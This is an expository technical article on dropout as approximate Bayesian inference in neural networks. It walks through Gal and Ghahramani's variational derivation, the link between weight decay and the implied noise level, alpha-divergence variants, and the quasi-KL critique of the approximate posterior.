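# Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference in neural networks, and its alpha-divergence variants

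## What do dropout and a posterior over weights mean?

Dropout is a method for training neural networks that switches off a random selection of units at every training step. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to match its training examples closely and then do badly on new ones. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that a network trained with dropout already has an approximate probability distribution over its weights. Running the same input through the network several times with dropout left on at prediction time gives a spread of answers, and many people now use the width of that spread to estimate how uncertain the prediction is.

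The argument connects dropout, an engineering trick, to Bayesian statistics, which describes unknown quantities with probability distributions and updates those distributions as data arrive. Later variants keep the construction but replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of mismatch between the approximate and exact distributions, with a member of a wider family, the alpha-divergences.

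### Networks and masks

A small network for regression takes an input vector $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\hat y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b).$$

Each entry of $\sigma(W_1x+b)$ is the output of one hidden unit, and $b$ is a vector of offsets. Deeper networks repeat the pattern. Training searches for weights that make a loss small, typically

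$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N (y_n-\hat y_n)^2+\lambda\left(\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2\right),$$

where the sum measures misfit on the $N$ training pairs and the term with $\lambda$, known as weight decay, pulls the weights towards zero. For classification, a softmax function turns the outputs into class probabilities, and the loss is minus the average log probability of the correct class.

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) give the full procedure in *Dropout*. Let $p$ be the probability of keeping a unit, so the dropout rate is $1-p$. (Some papers use $p$ for the dropout rate.) For each training example, the procedure draws a mask, which assigns each unit an independent number that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It multiplies each unit's output by its number, computes the loss of the resulting thinned network, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. At test time, it keeps every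 unit and multiplies its outgoing weights by $p$, so that the next layer receives the same input as it did on average during training. Dividing the surviving outputs by $p$ during training and leaving the weights unchanged at test time has the same effect.

Dropout was meant to break up what Hinton and colleagues called co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only alongside particular other units that correct its mistakes. When those other units are dropped at random, each unit has to be useful on its own. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network without extra tricks was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropping half the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights cut this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the pixels cut it to about 110.

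A linear model with one weight $w$ and one input shows where the protection comes from. If $r$ is the random 0 or 1, the squared error averaged over masks is

$$\mathbb E_r\left[(y-r\,w x)^2\right]=(y-p\,w x)^2+p(1-p)\,w^2x^2.$$

The last term penalizes large weights, and the penalty is stronger when the inputs are large. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) extended this to a broader class of models, in which dropout acts to first order like weight decay on rescaled features. This account doesn't require a probability distribution over weights.

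Dropout also had a model-averaging interpretation from the start. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ thinned networks, all sharing weights, and averaging the predictions of many different networks usually reduces error. With a single hidden layer and a softmax output, the network with scaled weights gives exactly the geometric mean of the class probabilities from all the thinned networks. In deeper networks the scaling is only an approximation, so Srivastava and colleagues compared it on MNIST with sampling masks at test time and averaging the predictions. It took about 50 samples to match the scaled network. More samples gave slightly lower error, but the difference was well within one standard deviation. They compared only error rates and did not use the disagreement among the sampled predictions.

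### What averaging over weights does

A Bayesian neural network treats the weights $W$ as unknown. Its ingredients are a prior, which describes the weights before any data, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of an output once the weights are fixed. Common choices for regression are

$$p(W)=\mathcal N(W;0,I),\qquad p(y\mid x,W)=\mathcal N\left(y;\hat y(x,W),\tau^{-1}\right),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is a Gaussian distribution and $\tau$ is the noise precision, one over the variance of the observation noise. (With brackets after it, $p$ is a probability distribution; alone it remains the keep probability.) Bayes' rule combines them with the training data $D$ into the posterior,

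$$p(W\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid W)\,p(W)}{p(D)},$$

and the predictive distribution for a new input $x^*$ averages over every setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,W)\,p(W\mid D)\,dW.$$

Up to constants, the negative log of the likelihood times the prior is a squared error plus weight decay. Ordinary training with that loss therefore looks for the peak of the posterior and ignores the rest of it.

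An example with one weight shows how using only the best weight understates uncertainty. Suppose $y=wx$ plus noise of variance 1, the prior is $w\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$, and we have a single observation, $y=2$ at $x=1$. The posterior is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12(2-w)^2-\tfrac12w^2)$, which is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance ½. The best weight is 1, and at $x=10$ it predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 1, which comes only from the noise. But after one observation, weights of 0.3 and 1.7 are still quite plausible, and they predict 3 and 17. Averaging over the posterior keeps the mean at 10 but raises the variance to $10^2\times\tfrac12+1=51$, a standard deviation of about 7.

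The same thing happens in classification. Suppose $wx$ feeds a logistic function whose output is the probability of class 1, and the posterior over $w$ is again Gaussian with mean 1 and variance ½. As $x$ grows, the probability given by the single best weight, $w = 1$, approaches 1. The probability averaged over the posterior levels off at about 0.92, which is the posterior probability that $w$ is positive. Gal and Ghahramani use a similar sketch to argue that a softmax output near 1 doesn't show that the model is confident, since an input far from all training data can produce it.

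The variance of 51 also separates into two kinds of uncertainty. The 1 is aleatoric uncertainty, from noise in the data, and the 50 is epistemic uncertainty, from lack of data. A hundred observations at $x=1$ instead of one would shrink the 50 to about 1 and leave the noise unchanged. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, give sensor noise as the typical example of aleatoric uncertainty and treat it as irreducible. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, qualifies this, since a better instrument would reduce the noise too. The distinction therefore assumes a fixed way of collecting data.

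Two scores recur in tests of these methods. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between the mean prediction and the truth. It measures fit and is blind to predictive spread. Test log-likelihood is the average log probability that the predictive distribution gives to held-out data:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(y_m^*\mid x_m^*,D).$$

If the true value at $x=10$ is 16, the narrow and wide predictions both miss by 6 and have the same RMSE, but the log-likelihood is −18.9 for the narrow one and −3.2 for the wide one. If the true value is exactly 10, the narrow prediction has the higher log-likelihood, −0.9 against −2.9. A prediction that is too wide lowers the log-likelihood, but one that is too narrow can lower it far more.

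### Why the posterior needs an approximation

The posterior is hard to compute because of the denominator in Bayes' rule, $p(D)=\int p(D\mid W)\,p(W)\,dW$, often called the evidence or marginal likelihood. This integral has a closed form in the one-weight model, but generally not in networks with non-linear units. Numerical integration is infeasible for networks of realistic size. Srivastava and colleagues trained an MNIST network with more than 65 million parameters, for which a grid with ten values per weight would need more than $10^{65{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations.

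Sampling avoids the grid. Radford Neal's 1995 thesis, as Gal recounts, introduced Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for this purpose. The method draws weight settings by simulating a physical system and assumes nothing about the posterior's shape, but it is slow. Where it is practical, Bayesian averaging can predict better than dropout. Srivastava and colleagues compared methods on a small genetics dataset, scoring them in bits, where higher is better. A Bayesian network scored 623, a dropout network 567, and an ordinary network with early stopping 440. The Bayesian network had only a few tens of units, while the dropout networks had thousands.

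Variational inference is the faster alternative. It picks a simple family of distributions $q(W)$ and searches within it for the member closest to the posterior, where closeness means a small Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\int q(W)\log\frac{q(W)}{p(W\mid D)}\,dW.$$

This is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It looks useless at first, since it contains the very posterior that nobody can compute. Bayes' rule gives a way out. Take the log of both sides, add and subtract $\log q(W)$, and average under $q$:

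$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid W)]-\mathrm{KL}[q(W)\,\|\,p(W)]}_{\text{variational objective}}+\mathrm{KL}[q(W)\,\|\,p(W\mid D)].$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the objective lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The objective involves only the likelihood, the prior and $q$. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is also a lower bound on $\log p(D)$. Its first term, the expected log-likelihood, favours weights that explain the data, while the KL term keeps $q$ close to the prior.

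In the one-weight example, let $q$ be a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Up to a constant, the objective is

$$-\tfrac12\left[(2-m)^2+s^2\right]-\tfrac12\left[m^2+s^2-\log s^2\right].$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $m=1$ and $s^2=\tfrac12$, the exact posterior. Without the second bracket, the KL term, the optimum moves to $m=2$ with $s^2=0$, and the distribution collapses to a single weight that fits the one observation perfectly.

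The recovery is exact here only because the posterior lies in the chosen family. When it does not, the direction of the divergence matters. If the posterior has two equal, well-separated humps and $q$ covers just one of them, the posterior density is half that of $q$ wherever $q$ has any probability, so $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$ is only $\log 2\approx0.69$. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$, would be enormous. Variational inference can therefore settle on a distribution that is much too narrow, which is the reason to try alpha-divergences instead.

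Gal and Ghahramani state their result in terms of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A covariance function specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The one-weight model is a simple example, since with $w\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$ the values $wx$ and $wx'$ have covariance $xx'$. Conditioning on data with Gaussian noise gives a predictive mean and variance by linear algebra, but the computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian distributions on its weights converges to a Gaussian process as the layer's width goes to infinity. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next.

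### Three unrelated alphas

The letter alpha has three meanings in this literature. One is the noise variance in Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each unit's output by a Gaussian random number with mean 1 instead of by 0 or 1. Srivastava and colleagues set this variance to $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, to match the variance of ordinary (Bernoulli) dropout. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) calls the variance alpha and writes it as $p/(1-p)$, because its $p$ is the dropout rate. Writing the noise variance as $\rho$ avoids the clash. Keeping 80% of units corresponds to $\rho=0.25$.

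Alpha is also the order of a divergence, as in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017). On the scale used here, alpha near 0 gives $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$ and alpha equal to 1 gives $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$, though some papers use a different scale. Both meanings can appear in one paper, such as *Alpha-Divergences in Variational Dropout* (2017), which applies the divergences to a method whose noise variance is also called alpha.

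*Self-Normalizing Neural Networks* (Klambauer, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2017) introduced "alpha dropout" for networks whose activations settle at mean 0 and variance 1. It sets a dropped unit to about −1.76 instead of 0, then shifts and rescales the outputs to restore that mean and variance. Despite its name, it has no connection with divergences or posteriors.

### The first Bayesian readings

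Hinton and colleagues had already compared dropout with Bayesian model averaging, noting that dropout weights all thinned networks equally, whereas the Bayesian method weights each by its posterior probability. Wang and Manning (2013), in *Fast dropout training*, replaced the random masks with a Gaussian approximation to speed up training, and Kingma and colleagues credit them with showing that the resulting method maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Maeda (2014), in *A Bayesian encourages dropout*, treated the masks as random and the weights as parameters to optimise. If $q$ is the prior over masks, the KL term vanishes and maximising the bound is ordinary dropout training. The bound is tight only when $q$ equals the posterior over masks, so Maeda proposed learning the dropout rate from the data. This interpretation assumes one mask for the whole dataset, while standard dropout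 draws a new one for every example. It also gives each weight a single value rather than a distribution. Gal and Ghahramani kept the ordinary 0-or-1 masks but put the distribution on the weights, since dropping a hidden unit is the same as zeroing a column of the next weight matrix.

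## Why does dropout training amount to variational inference?

Dropout applies random noise to a network's units, while a Bayesian neural network treats the weights as random. Gal and Ghahramani, who circulated their derivation in 2015 and published it in 2016, first rewrite the noise on the units as noise on the weights. They then write the variational objective for the resulting distribution over weights and simplify it until it matches the loss already used in dropout training.

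### From masked units to random weights

Let $h$ hold the outputs of $J$ units, and let $M$ be the $d\times J$ matrix of trained weights that connects them to the $d$ units of the next layer. Dropout draws a 0-or-1 mask $z$ with one entry per unit and passes on $M(z\odot h)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Writing $\mathrm{diag}(z)$ for the diagonal matrix with $z$ on its diagonal,

$$M(z\odot h)=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\,h=Wh,\qquad W=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z).$$

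Multiplying $M$ by $\mathrm{diag}(z)$ keeps column $j$ where $z_j=1$ and sets it to zero where $z_j=0$. Take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0.5\\1&3&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\4\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dropping the second unit gives $M(1,0,4)^\top=(4,-7)^\top$. Zeroing the second column of $M$ and passing on all of $h$ gives the same answer.

Dropping inputs works the same way on the first weight matrix. A pass through a thinned network is therefore equivalent to a pass through a full network with weights $W_1=M_1\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1)$ and $W_2=M_2\,\mathrm{diag}(z_2)$. This equivalence is exact at any depth and for any non-linearity, because each mask multiplies the input to a weight matrix.

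The random mask defines a distribution $q(W)$ over weight matrices. Column $j$ of $W$ equals $m_j$, the corresponding column of $M$, with probability $p$, and is zero otherwise. The columns are independent, but the entries within a column are perfectly correlated because they switch on and off together. The mean of $W$ is $pM$, the matrix that standard dropout uses at test time. The only free parameters are the entries of $M$, so $q$ has no more parameters than the ordinary network. A Gaussian with its own variance for every weight would have twice as many. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives this as a main reason for preferring the Bernoulli version in large image networks.

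### The likelihood term becomes the dropout loss

Variational inference looks for the $M$ that minimises

$$F(M)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb E_{q}\left[\log p(y_n\mid x_n,W)\right]+\mathrm{KL}[q(W)\,\|\,p(W)],$$

which is the variational objective with its sign flipped. The keep probability $p$ stays fixed throughout. For regression with noise precision $\tau$,

$$-\log p(y_n\mid x_n,W)=\frac{\tau}{2}\|y_n-\hat y(x_n,W)\|^2+\text{const}.$$

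The expectation is an average over every possible mask, and a layer of 1,000 units has $2^{1000}$ of them. Gal and Ghahramani replace each of the $N$ expectations with a single random draw, $\hat W_n=M\,\mathrm{diag}(\hat z_n)$. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. In the one-weight model with $y=2$, $x=1$, $m=1$ and $p=0.9$, the squared error is 1 when the mask keeps the input and 4 when the mask drops it, so the average over draws is 1.3, which equals the expectation.

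Each data point gets its own mask here, even though the Bayesian model has one unknown $W$ for all the data. The sum contains $N$ separate expectations under the same $q$, and we can estimate each with its own sample, so the separate masks are part of the estimator, not the model. Maeda's earlier interpretation needed one mask for the whole dataset because in that interpretation the mask itself was the unknown quantity.

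Because the distribution of $z$ does not depend on $M$, the gradient of the average over masks equals the average of the gradients. Backpropagating through one randomly thinned network therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $F$. This fails if $p$ is also learned, because the distribution of $z$ then changes during training. The estimate stays unbiased on a random batch of $B$ examples if the batch's likelihood term is scaled by $N/B$.

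Dividing the estimate of $F$ by $N\tau$ does not move its minimum and gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\frac12\|y_n-\hat y(x_n,\hat W_n)\|^2+\frac{1}{N\tau}\mathrm{KL}[q(W)\,\|\,p(W)].$$

The first term is the usual squared-error loss with a random mask for each example, here with a factor of ½. Dropout users add weight decay, $\lambda\|M\|^2$. The two objectives therefore have the same gradients if

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial M}\mathrm{KL}[q(W)\,\|\,p(W)]=\frac{\partial}{\partial M}N\tau\lambda\|M\|^2.$$

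Gal calls this the KL condition. When it holds, dropout training and variational inference take the same optimisation steps, up to a constant factor that the learning rate absorbs. For classification, the softmax loss is already a negative log-likelihood, so the same argument holds with $\tau=1$.

### The KL term becomes weight decay

Suppose the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $l^{-2}$, where $l$ is the prior length-scale. Then $q$ and the prior are different kinds of distribution. The first puts all its probability on a finite set of matrices, and the second gives any finite set probability zero, so the KL divergence between them is not finite, as critics have since objected. Gal and Ghahramani get around this by giving each point a little width. Column $j$, which has $d$ entries, now follows a mixture of two narrow Gaussians with standard deviation $s$:

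$$q(w_j)=p\,\mathcal N(w_j;m_j,s^2I)+(1-p)\,\mathcal N(w_j;0,s^2I).$$

The KL divergence splits into two parts, the average of minus the log prior and minus the entropy of $q$. The average is exact and easy, because it depends only on the mean squared length of $w_j$, which is $p\|m_j\|^2+ds^2$:

$$\mathbb E_q[-\log p(w_j)]=\frac{l^2}{2}\left(p\|m_j\|^2+ds^2\right)+\frac d2\log\frac{2\pi}{l^2}.$$

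The entropy of a mixture has no closed form. If the two Gaussians barely overlap, though, a sample reveals which of them it came from, and the entropy is that of one Gaussian plus the entropy of the choice between them:

$$\text{entropy}\approx\frac d2\log(2\pi e s^2)+h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Subtracting,

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w_j)\,\|\,p(w_j)]\approx\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|m_j\|^2-h(p)+\frac d2\left(l^2s^2-1-\log(l^2s^2)\right).$$

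Only the first term depends on the trained weights. Summed over columns it is $\tfrac{p\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2$, which is weight decay.

The approximation is accurate when $s$ is small, because the two Gaussians barely overlap once the length of $m_j$ is many times $s$. Even when they overlap completely, the approximation overstates the entropy by at most $h(p)\le\log 2\approx0.69$ per column. The proof in *KL condition*, an appendix to Gal's thesis, instead assumes many hidden units and treats the gaps between the Gaussians' centres as random draws from a standard normal, which puts the centres far apart in high dimensions. Neither assumption is safe, because training does not make the columns of $M$ look like random draws, and in the last layer of a network with a single output every column has just one entry.

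Gal and Ghahramani suggest an $s$ as small as the computer's rounding error, such as $10^{-33}$ in high-precision arithmetic. Noise of that size has practically no effect on the network's output, so the forward pass can use $M\,\mathrm{diag}(\hat z)$ as before. The choice of $s$ does affect the value of the KL term, however. For a single weight with $m=1$, $p=0.9$ and $l=1$, the KL is about 1.9 at $s=0.1$ and about 75.6 at $s=10^{-33}$. The part that depends on $m$ is $0.45\,m^2$ in both cases, so the gradient with respect to $m$ is the same, but the bound on the log evidence is looser by about 74 for every weight. *Deep Insights*, a later chapter of the thesis, notes that the bound diverges as $s$ goes to zero.

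### What the entropy term does

With $p$ fixed, $h(p)$ is a constant and drops out. It matters if someone uses the same objective to choose $p$. In the one-weight model, with $y=2$ at $x=1$, noise variance 1 and $l=1$, the objective up to constants is

$$\tfrac12\left[p(2-m)^2+4(1-p)\right]+\tfrac p2m^2-h(p).$$

Its minimum over $m$ is at $m=1$ for every $p$. Substituting $m=1$ leaves $2-p-h(p)$. The entropy $h(p)$ moves the best choice of $p$ from $1$, which is no dropout, to about $0.73$.

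The example also shows how far $q$ can be from the exact posterior, which in this model is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance ½. At $p=0.9$, $q$ puts 90% of its probability at 1 and 10% at 0, so its mean is 0.9 and its variance is 0.09. Since $m$ is always 1 here, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25 for any keep probability.

In larger networks, the entropy term can make the variational bound a poor guide to choosing $p$. The term includes one $h(p)$ for every column, so a wide layer pulls $p$ towards one half, where $h$ is largest. *Deep Insights* describes an experiment on a one-dimensional synthetic dataset, with four hidden layers of 1,024 units and several dropout rates. When the model assumed a noise precision of 50, settings with a higher variational bound also had a higher test log-likelihood. At a precision of 10, which Gal gives elsewhere in the thesis as the data's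 true value, dropping half the units gave a higher bound than dropping none but a worse test log-likelihood. With a thousand times more data, the two measures agreed again, which fits Gal's suggestion that the prior terms had outweighed the data. Gal also lists other possible causes, such as a badly chosen prior or $p$ being part of the model rather than the approximation. The derivation justifies training $M$ at a given $p$ but gives much weaker grounds for choosing $p$, and the thesis recommends tuning the dropout rate on validation log-likelihood.

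### Reading the noise level off the weight decay

Matching the KL term to the weight decay gives $\lambda=p\,l^2/(2N\tau)$, or

$$\tau=\frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

For $p=0.9$, $l=1$, $N=1000$ and $\lambda=0.0001$,

$$\tau=\frac{0.9\times1}{2\times1000\times0.0001}=4.5,$$

so the implied noise standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{4.5}\approx0.47$, in the units of $y$. Setting $p=1$ recovers the ordinary relation between weight decay and a Gaussian prior. Dropout changes the formula only by the factor $p$, which appears because the prior penalizes a column only when the mask keeps it.

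The formula depends on two conventions that some software does not follow. Many packages minimise the mean squared error without the factor of ½, and Gal notes that the 2 in the denominator then disappears. In the example this doubles $\tau$ to 9 and lowers the noise standard deviation to 0.33. The derivation also assumes that the surviving units are not rescaled, but most current software divides them by $p$ during training, so the stored weights are $V=pM$ and the penalty is $\lambda\|V\|^2$. Substituting $M=V/p$ gives $\tau=l^2/(2pN\lambda)$, or about 5.6 in the example. With both changes $\tau$ is about 11 and the noise standard deviation 0.30, so ignoring these conventions can overstate the noise by more than half.

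Users of dropout never set the length-scale $l$, which controls the prior on the first layer's weights. Giving these weights a prior variance of $l^{-2}$ is equivalent to giving them a variance of 1 and dividing the inputs by $l$, so $l$ has the units of the inputs. Gal illustrates its effect with sine non-linearities, for which the input weights are frequencies. A long length-scale makes large weights unlikely and so favours slowly varying functions, while a short one allows rapid variation. Gal found the same pattern with tanh and sigmoid units when sampling functions from the prior of four-layer networks. Networks of rectified linear units, which output $\max(0,a)$ for input $a$, were mostly insensitive to $l$ apart from the size of their outputs. This makes sense because shrinking all the weights of such a network, with offsets to match, rescales the function without changing its shape.

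Because $\tau$ depends on $l^2$, $\lambda$ alone does not fix the noise level. With $l=0.1$ instead of 1, the same trained network in the example gives a standard deviation of 4.7 instead of 0.47. In their regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani set $l=0.01$ for most datasets, searched for the $\tau$ that gave the best validation log-likelihood, and computed the weight decay $\lambda$ from the formula. At $N=1000$, $\tau=4.5$ and a dropout rate of 0.05, this gives a weight decay of only about $10^{-8}$.

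The formula has awkward consequences for networks trained without a Bayesian interpretation in mind. Collecting ten times more data without changing $\lambda$ raises the implied noise variance tenfold, although the noise in the data has not changed. A network trained with dropout and no weight decay has $\lambda=0$, which requires either infinite precision or an infinitely wide prior. If two layers have different keep probabilities but the same $\lambda$, their priors must have different length-scales, because the layers share a single $\tau$. Gal and Ghahramani conclude that the weight decay of each layer should be proportional to its keep probability.

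### The route through deep Gaussian processes

Gal and Ghahramani first derived the result for Gaussian processes. They begin with a covariance function built from the network's non-linearity,

$$k(x,x')=\mathbb E_{w,b}\left[\sigma(w^\top x+b)\,\sigma(w^\top x'+b)\right],$$

where $w$ has a standard Gaussian distribution. They then replace the expectation with an average over $J$ random draws:

$$\hat k(x,x')=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sigma(w_j^\top x+b_j)\,\sigma(w_j^\top x'+b_j).$$

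For fixed $w_j$ and $b_j$, a Gaussian process with covariance $\hat k$ has the same distribution as

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x+b_j),\qquad a_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

since the sum is Gaussian and its covariance between $x$ and $x'$ is $\hat k(x,x')$. This is a network with one hidden layer of $J$ units. The $w_j$ are the rows of $W_1$ and the $a_j$ are the entries of $W_2$, so a posterior over functions has become a posterior over weights, and the steps above apply. The factor $1/\sqrt J$ does not appear in most implementations. Absorbing it into the output weights gives them a prior variance of $1/J$, and their weight decay is then $J$ times heavier.

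Deeper networks correspond to deep Gaussian processes. Gal and Ghahramani choose a different covariance function for the later layers and estimate it with a single random draw. Using the same covariance function at every level would put a product of two random matrices between consecutive layers, unlike in an ordinary network.

Gal and Ghahramani claim that dropout is equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process. This involves two approximations. First, a finite network replaces the process's covariance function $k$ with an estimate $\hat k$. With 50 hidden units and 1,000 data points, $\hat k$ gives a covariance matrix of rank at most 50, whereas $k$ would usually give one of full rank. Second, a simpler distribution $q$ replaces the exact posterior. Variational inference reduces only the second error, because it minimises the KL divergence to the posterior of the finite network.

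The derivation therefore does not need a Gaussian process. Putting a Gaussian prior on the weights of a finite network and taking $q$ to be the dropout distribution gives the same objective. Gal and Ghahramani's paper on convolutional networks does this, and their *On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference* extends the argument to arbitrary architectures, including some with no obvious Gaussian process counterpart.

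The longer route is still useful because it connects a network's non-linearity to a covariance function, and so to how the uncertainty should behave far from the data. It also helps with some design choices. If a network takes two inputs, $x$ and $y$, combining them inside one hidden layer corresponds to a covariance function on the joined input, whereas giving each its own hidden layer and adding the results corresponds to a sum of two separate covariance functions. Someone who believes that the effects of $x$ and $y$ add up has a reason to choose the second design.

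### Convolutions, recurrent layers and other kinds of noise

A convolutional layer slides small weight patterns, or kernels, across an image. Gal and Ghahramani rewrite this as a matrix product. A 28×28 image has 576 patches of 5×5 pixels, which form a 576×25 matrix with one patch per row. Twenty kernels form a 25×20 matrix with one kernel per column, and multiplying the two matrices gives all 11,520 outputs. Drawing a separate random 0 or 1 for each pair of kernel and patch then amounts to applying dropout to each output before any pooling, which shrinks the image by summarising neighbouring values.

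This gives each patch its own random copy of the kernels, with a shared mean. A more literal Bayesian reading would draw the kernels once for the whole image, so each kernel would be dropped everywhere or nowhere. Gal's treatment of recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, follows the literal reading. It draws the weights once per sequence, so the same units are dropped at every step. Applied to the matrix that turns words into vectors, this removes a chosen word everywhere it occurs in the sentence. The two treatments of shared weights are hard to reconcile, but the recurrent one shows that the Bayesian reading can suggest new methods as well as describe old ones.

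The derivation also implies that every weight layer should have dropout. At the time, most image networks used it only in the final fully connected layers. Gal interprets such a network as a fixed transformation of the image followed by a small Bayesian network, so the spread of the network's predictions leaves out uncertainty about the earlier layers.

Other kinds of noise correspond to other choices of $q$:

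| Method | Random weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli dropout | $M\,\mathrm{diag}(z)$ | one 0-or-1 value per unit |
| DropConnect | $M\odot Z$ | one 0-or-1 value per weight |
| Gaussian dropout | $M\,\mathrm{diag}(\epsilon)$ | one draw from $\mathcal N(1,\rho)$ per unit |
| Additive Gaussian noise | $M+E$ | one draw from $\mathcal N(0,v)$ per weight |

The likelihood half of the argument holds for all of them, since it only needs noise whose distribution does not depend on $M$. The KL half has to be checked for each one. It holds for DropConnect because each weight is a column with one entry, so the same calculation again gives $\tfrac{p\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2$.

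Gaussian dropout does not pass so easily. Its random column $\epsilon_jm_j$ always lies on the line through zero and $m_j$. Adding the same narrow noise of width $s$ and keeping the Gaussian prior, the KL divergence for one column is

$$\frac{l^2}{2}(1+\rho)\|m_j\|^2-\frac12\log\left(s^2+\rho\|m_j\|^2\right)+\text{const}.$$

The logarithm pushes columns away from zero, and ordinary weight decay has no such term. A Gaussian prior therefore does not give plain weight decay here, so Gal and Ghahramani's statement that their results extend to Gaussian noise needs a qualification. Gal's thesis points instead to an improper log-uniform prior, which Kingma and colleagues had shown to satisfy the KL condition.

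### Which steps are exact

| Step | Status | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Masked units become zeroed columns | exact | none |
| Squared error becomes a Gaussian log-likelihood | exact up to a constant | none, if the noise really is Gaussian with constant variance |
| One mask per example replaces the expectation | exact on average | noise in each training step |
| Narrow Gaussians replace point masses | approximate | the value of the KL depends on an arbitrary $s$ |
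| KL becomes weight decay | approximate | overlap between the Gaussians, negligible for tiny $s$ |
| A finite network replaces the deep Gaussian process | approximate | finite width; this step is unnecessary for Bayesian neural networks |
| $q$ replaces the posterior | approximate | unknown, and possibly large |

Gal also gives a version in which the KL step is exact. The prior puts probability proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{l^2}{2}\|w\|^2)$ on each $w$ in a finite set of weight vectors, such as those a computer can store. The prior and $q$ are then both discrete, and the divergence for a column is $\tfrac{p\,l^2}{2}\|m_j\|^2-h(p)+\log Z$, where $Z$ is the prior's normalising constant. This expression does not depend on $s$ and stays finite. Strictly, $M$ can now take only values from that finite set, so gradient descent only approximates a search over those values.

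Gal concludes that a network already trained with dropout is a Bayesian neural network. This is a fair description of the optimisation if the network has weight decay and the user accepts the prior and noise level that the weight decay implies. But the optimisation only finds the best member of a restricted family of distributions. The error in the last row of the table matters most for uncertainty estimates, and the derivation does not bound it.

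## Is dropout's distribution over weights a valid approximate posterior?

Introductions to the subject, such as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), still describe each pass with dropout on as a sample from an approximate posterior. Critics object that dropout's $q$ puts all its probability on a finite set of weight matrices, so its KL divergence to the posterior does not exist in the usual sense. They also object that the positions of those matrices depend heavily on how dropout works, whatever the data.

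### Why the KL divergence is undefined

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, examined the KL term that the original derivation had approximated. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$ averages $\log(q/p)$ under $q$. This ratio is defined only if $q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $p$, meaning that $q$ gives zero probability to every region that has zero probability under $p$.

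Gaussian dropout confines each random column of weights to a line through zero. For a column of two weights, a Gaussian over the whole plane gives that line probability zero because the line has no area, while the dropout distribution gives it probability one. Their densities cannot be compared directly, since the first measures probability per unit of area and the second per unit of length. Bernoulli dropout has the same problem, with isolated points in place of a line. The log-uniform prior often paired with Gaussian dropout has a separate fault.

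Some textbooks define the divergence as infinite in such cases. This does not fix the method, because the divergence would be infinite for every trained matrix $M$ and training could not minimise it.

Gal's two workarounds, the narrow Gaussians and the prior on a finite grid, seemed to give the same optimal $M$. But Gal did not explain how to get from the grid back to a problem with gradients. Hron and colleagues warn that defining this step as whatever yields weight decay would make the argument circular.

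### The quasi-KL divergence

Hron and colleagues repaired the argument by taking limits. They let the width $s$ of the narrow Gaussians shrink to zero, and separately let the grid become ever finer. In both cases the KL divergence grows without bound, but the growing part does not depend on $q$ or on the prior. Subtracting it leaves the same limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{QKL}[q\,\|\,p]=\mathbb E_q\left[\log\frac{q(W)}{p(W)}\right].$$

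It looks like the ordinary KL divergence, but here $q(W)$ is the probability of a point and $p(W)$ is a density. For one column of $d$ weights, with keep probability $p$ and prior length-scale $l$, it equals

$$\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|m\|^2-h(p)+\frac d2\log\frac{2\pi}{l^2},$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the mask.

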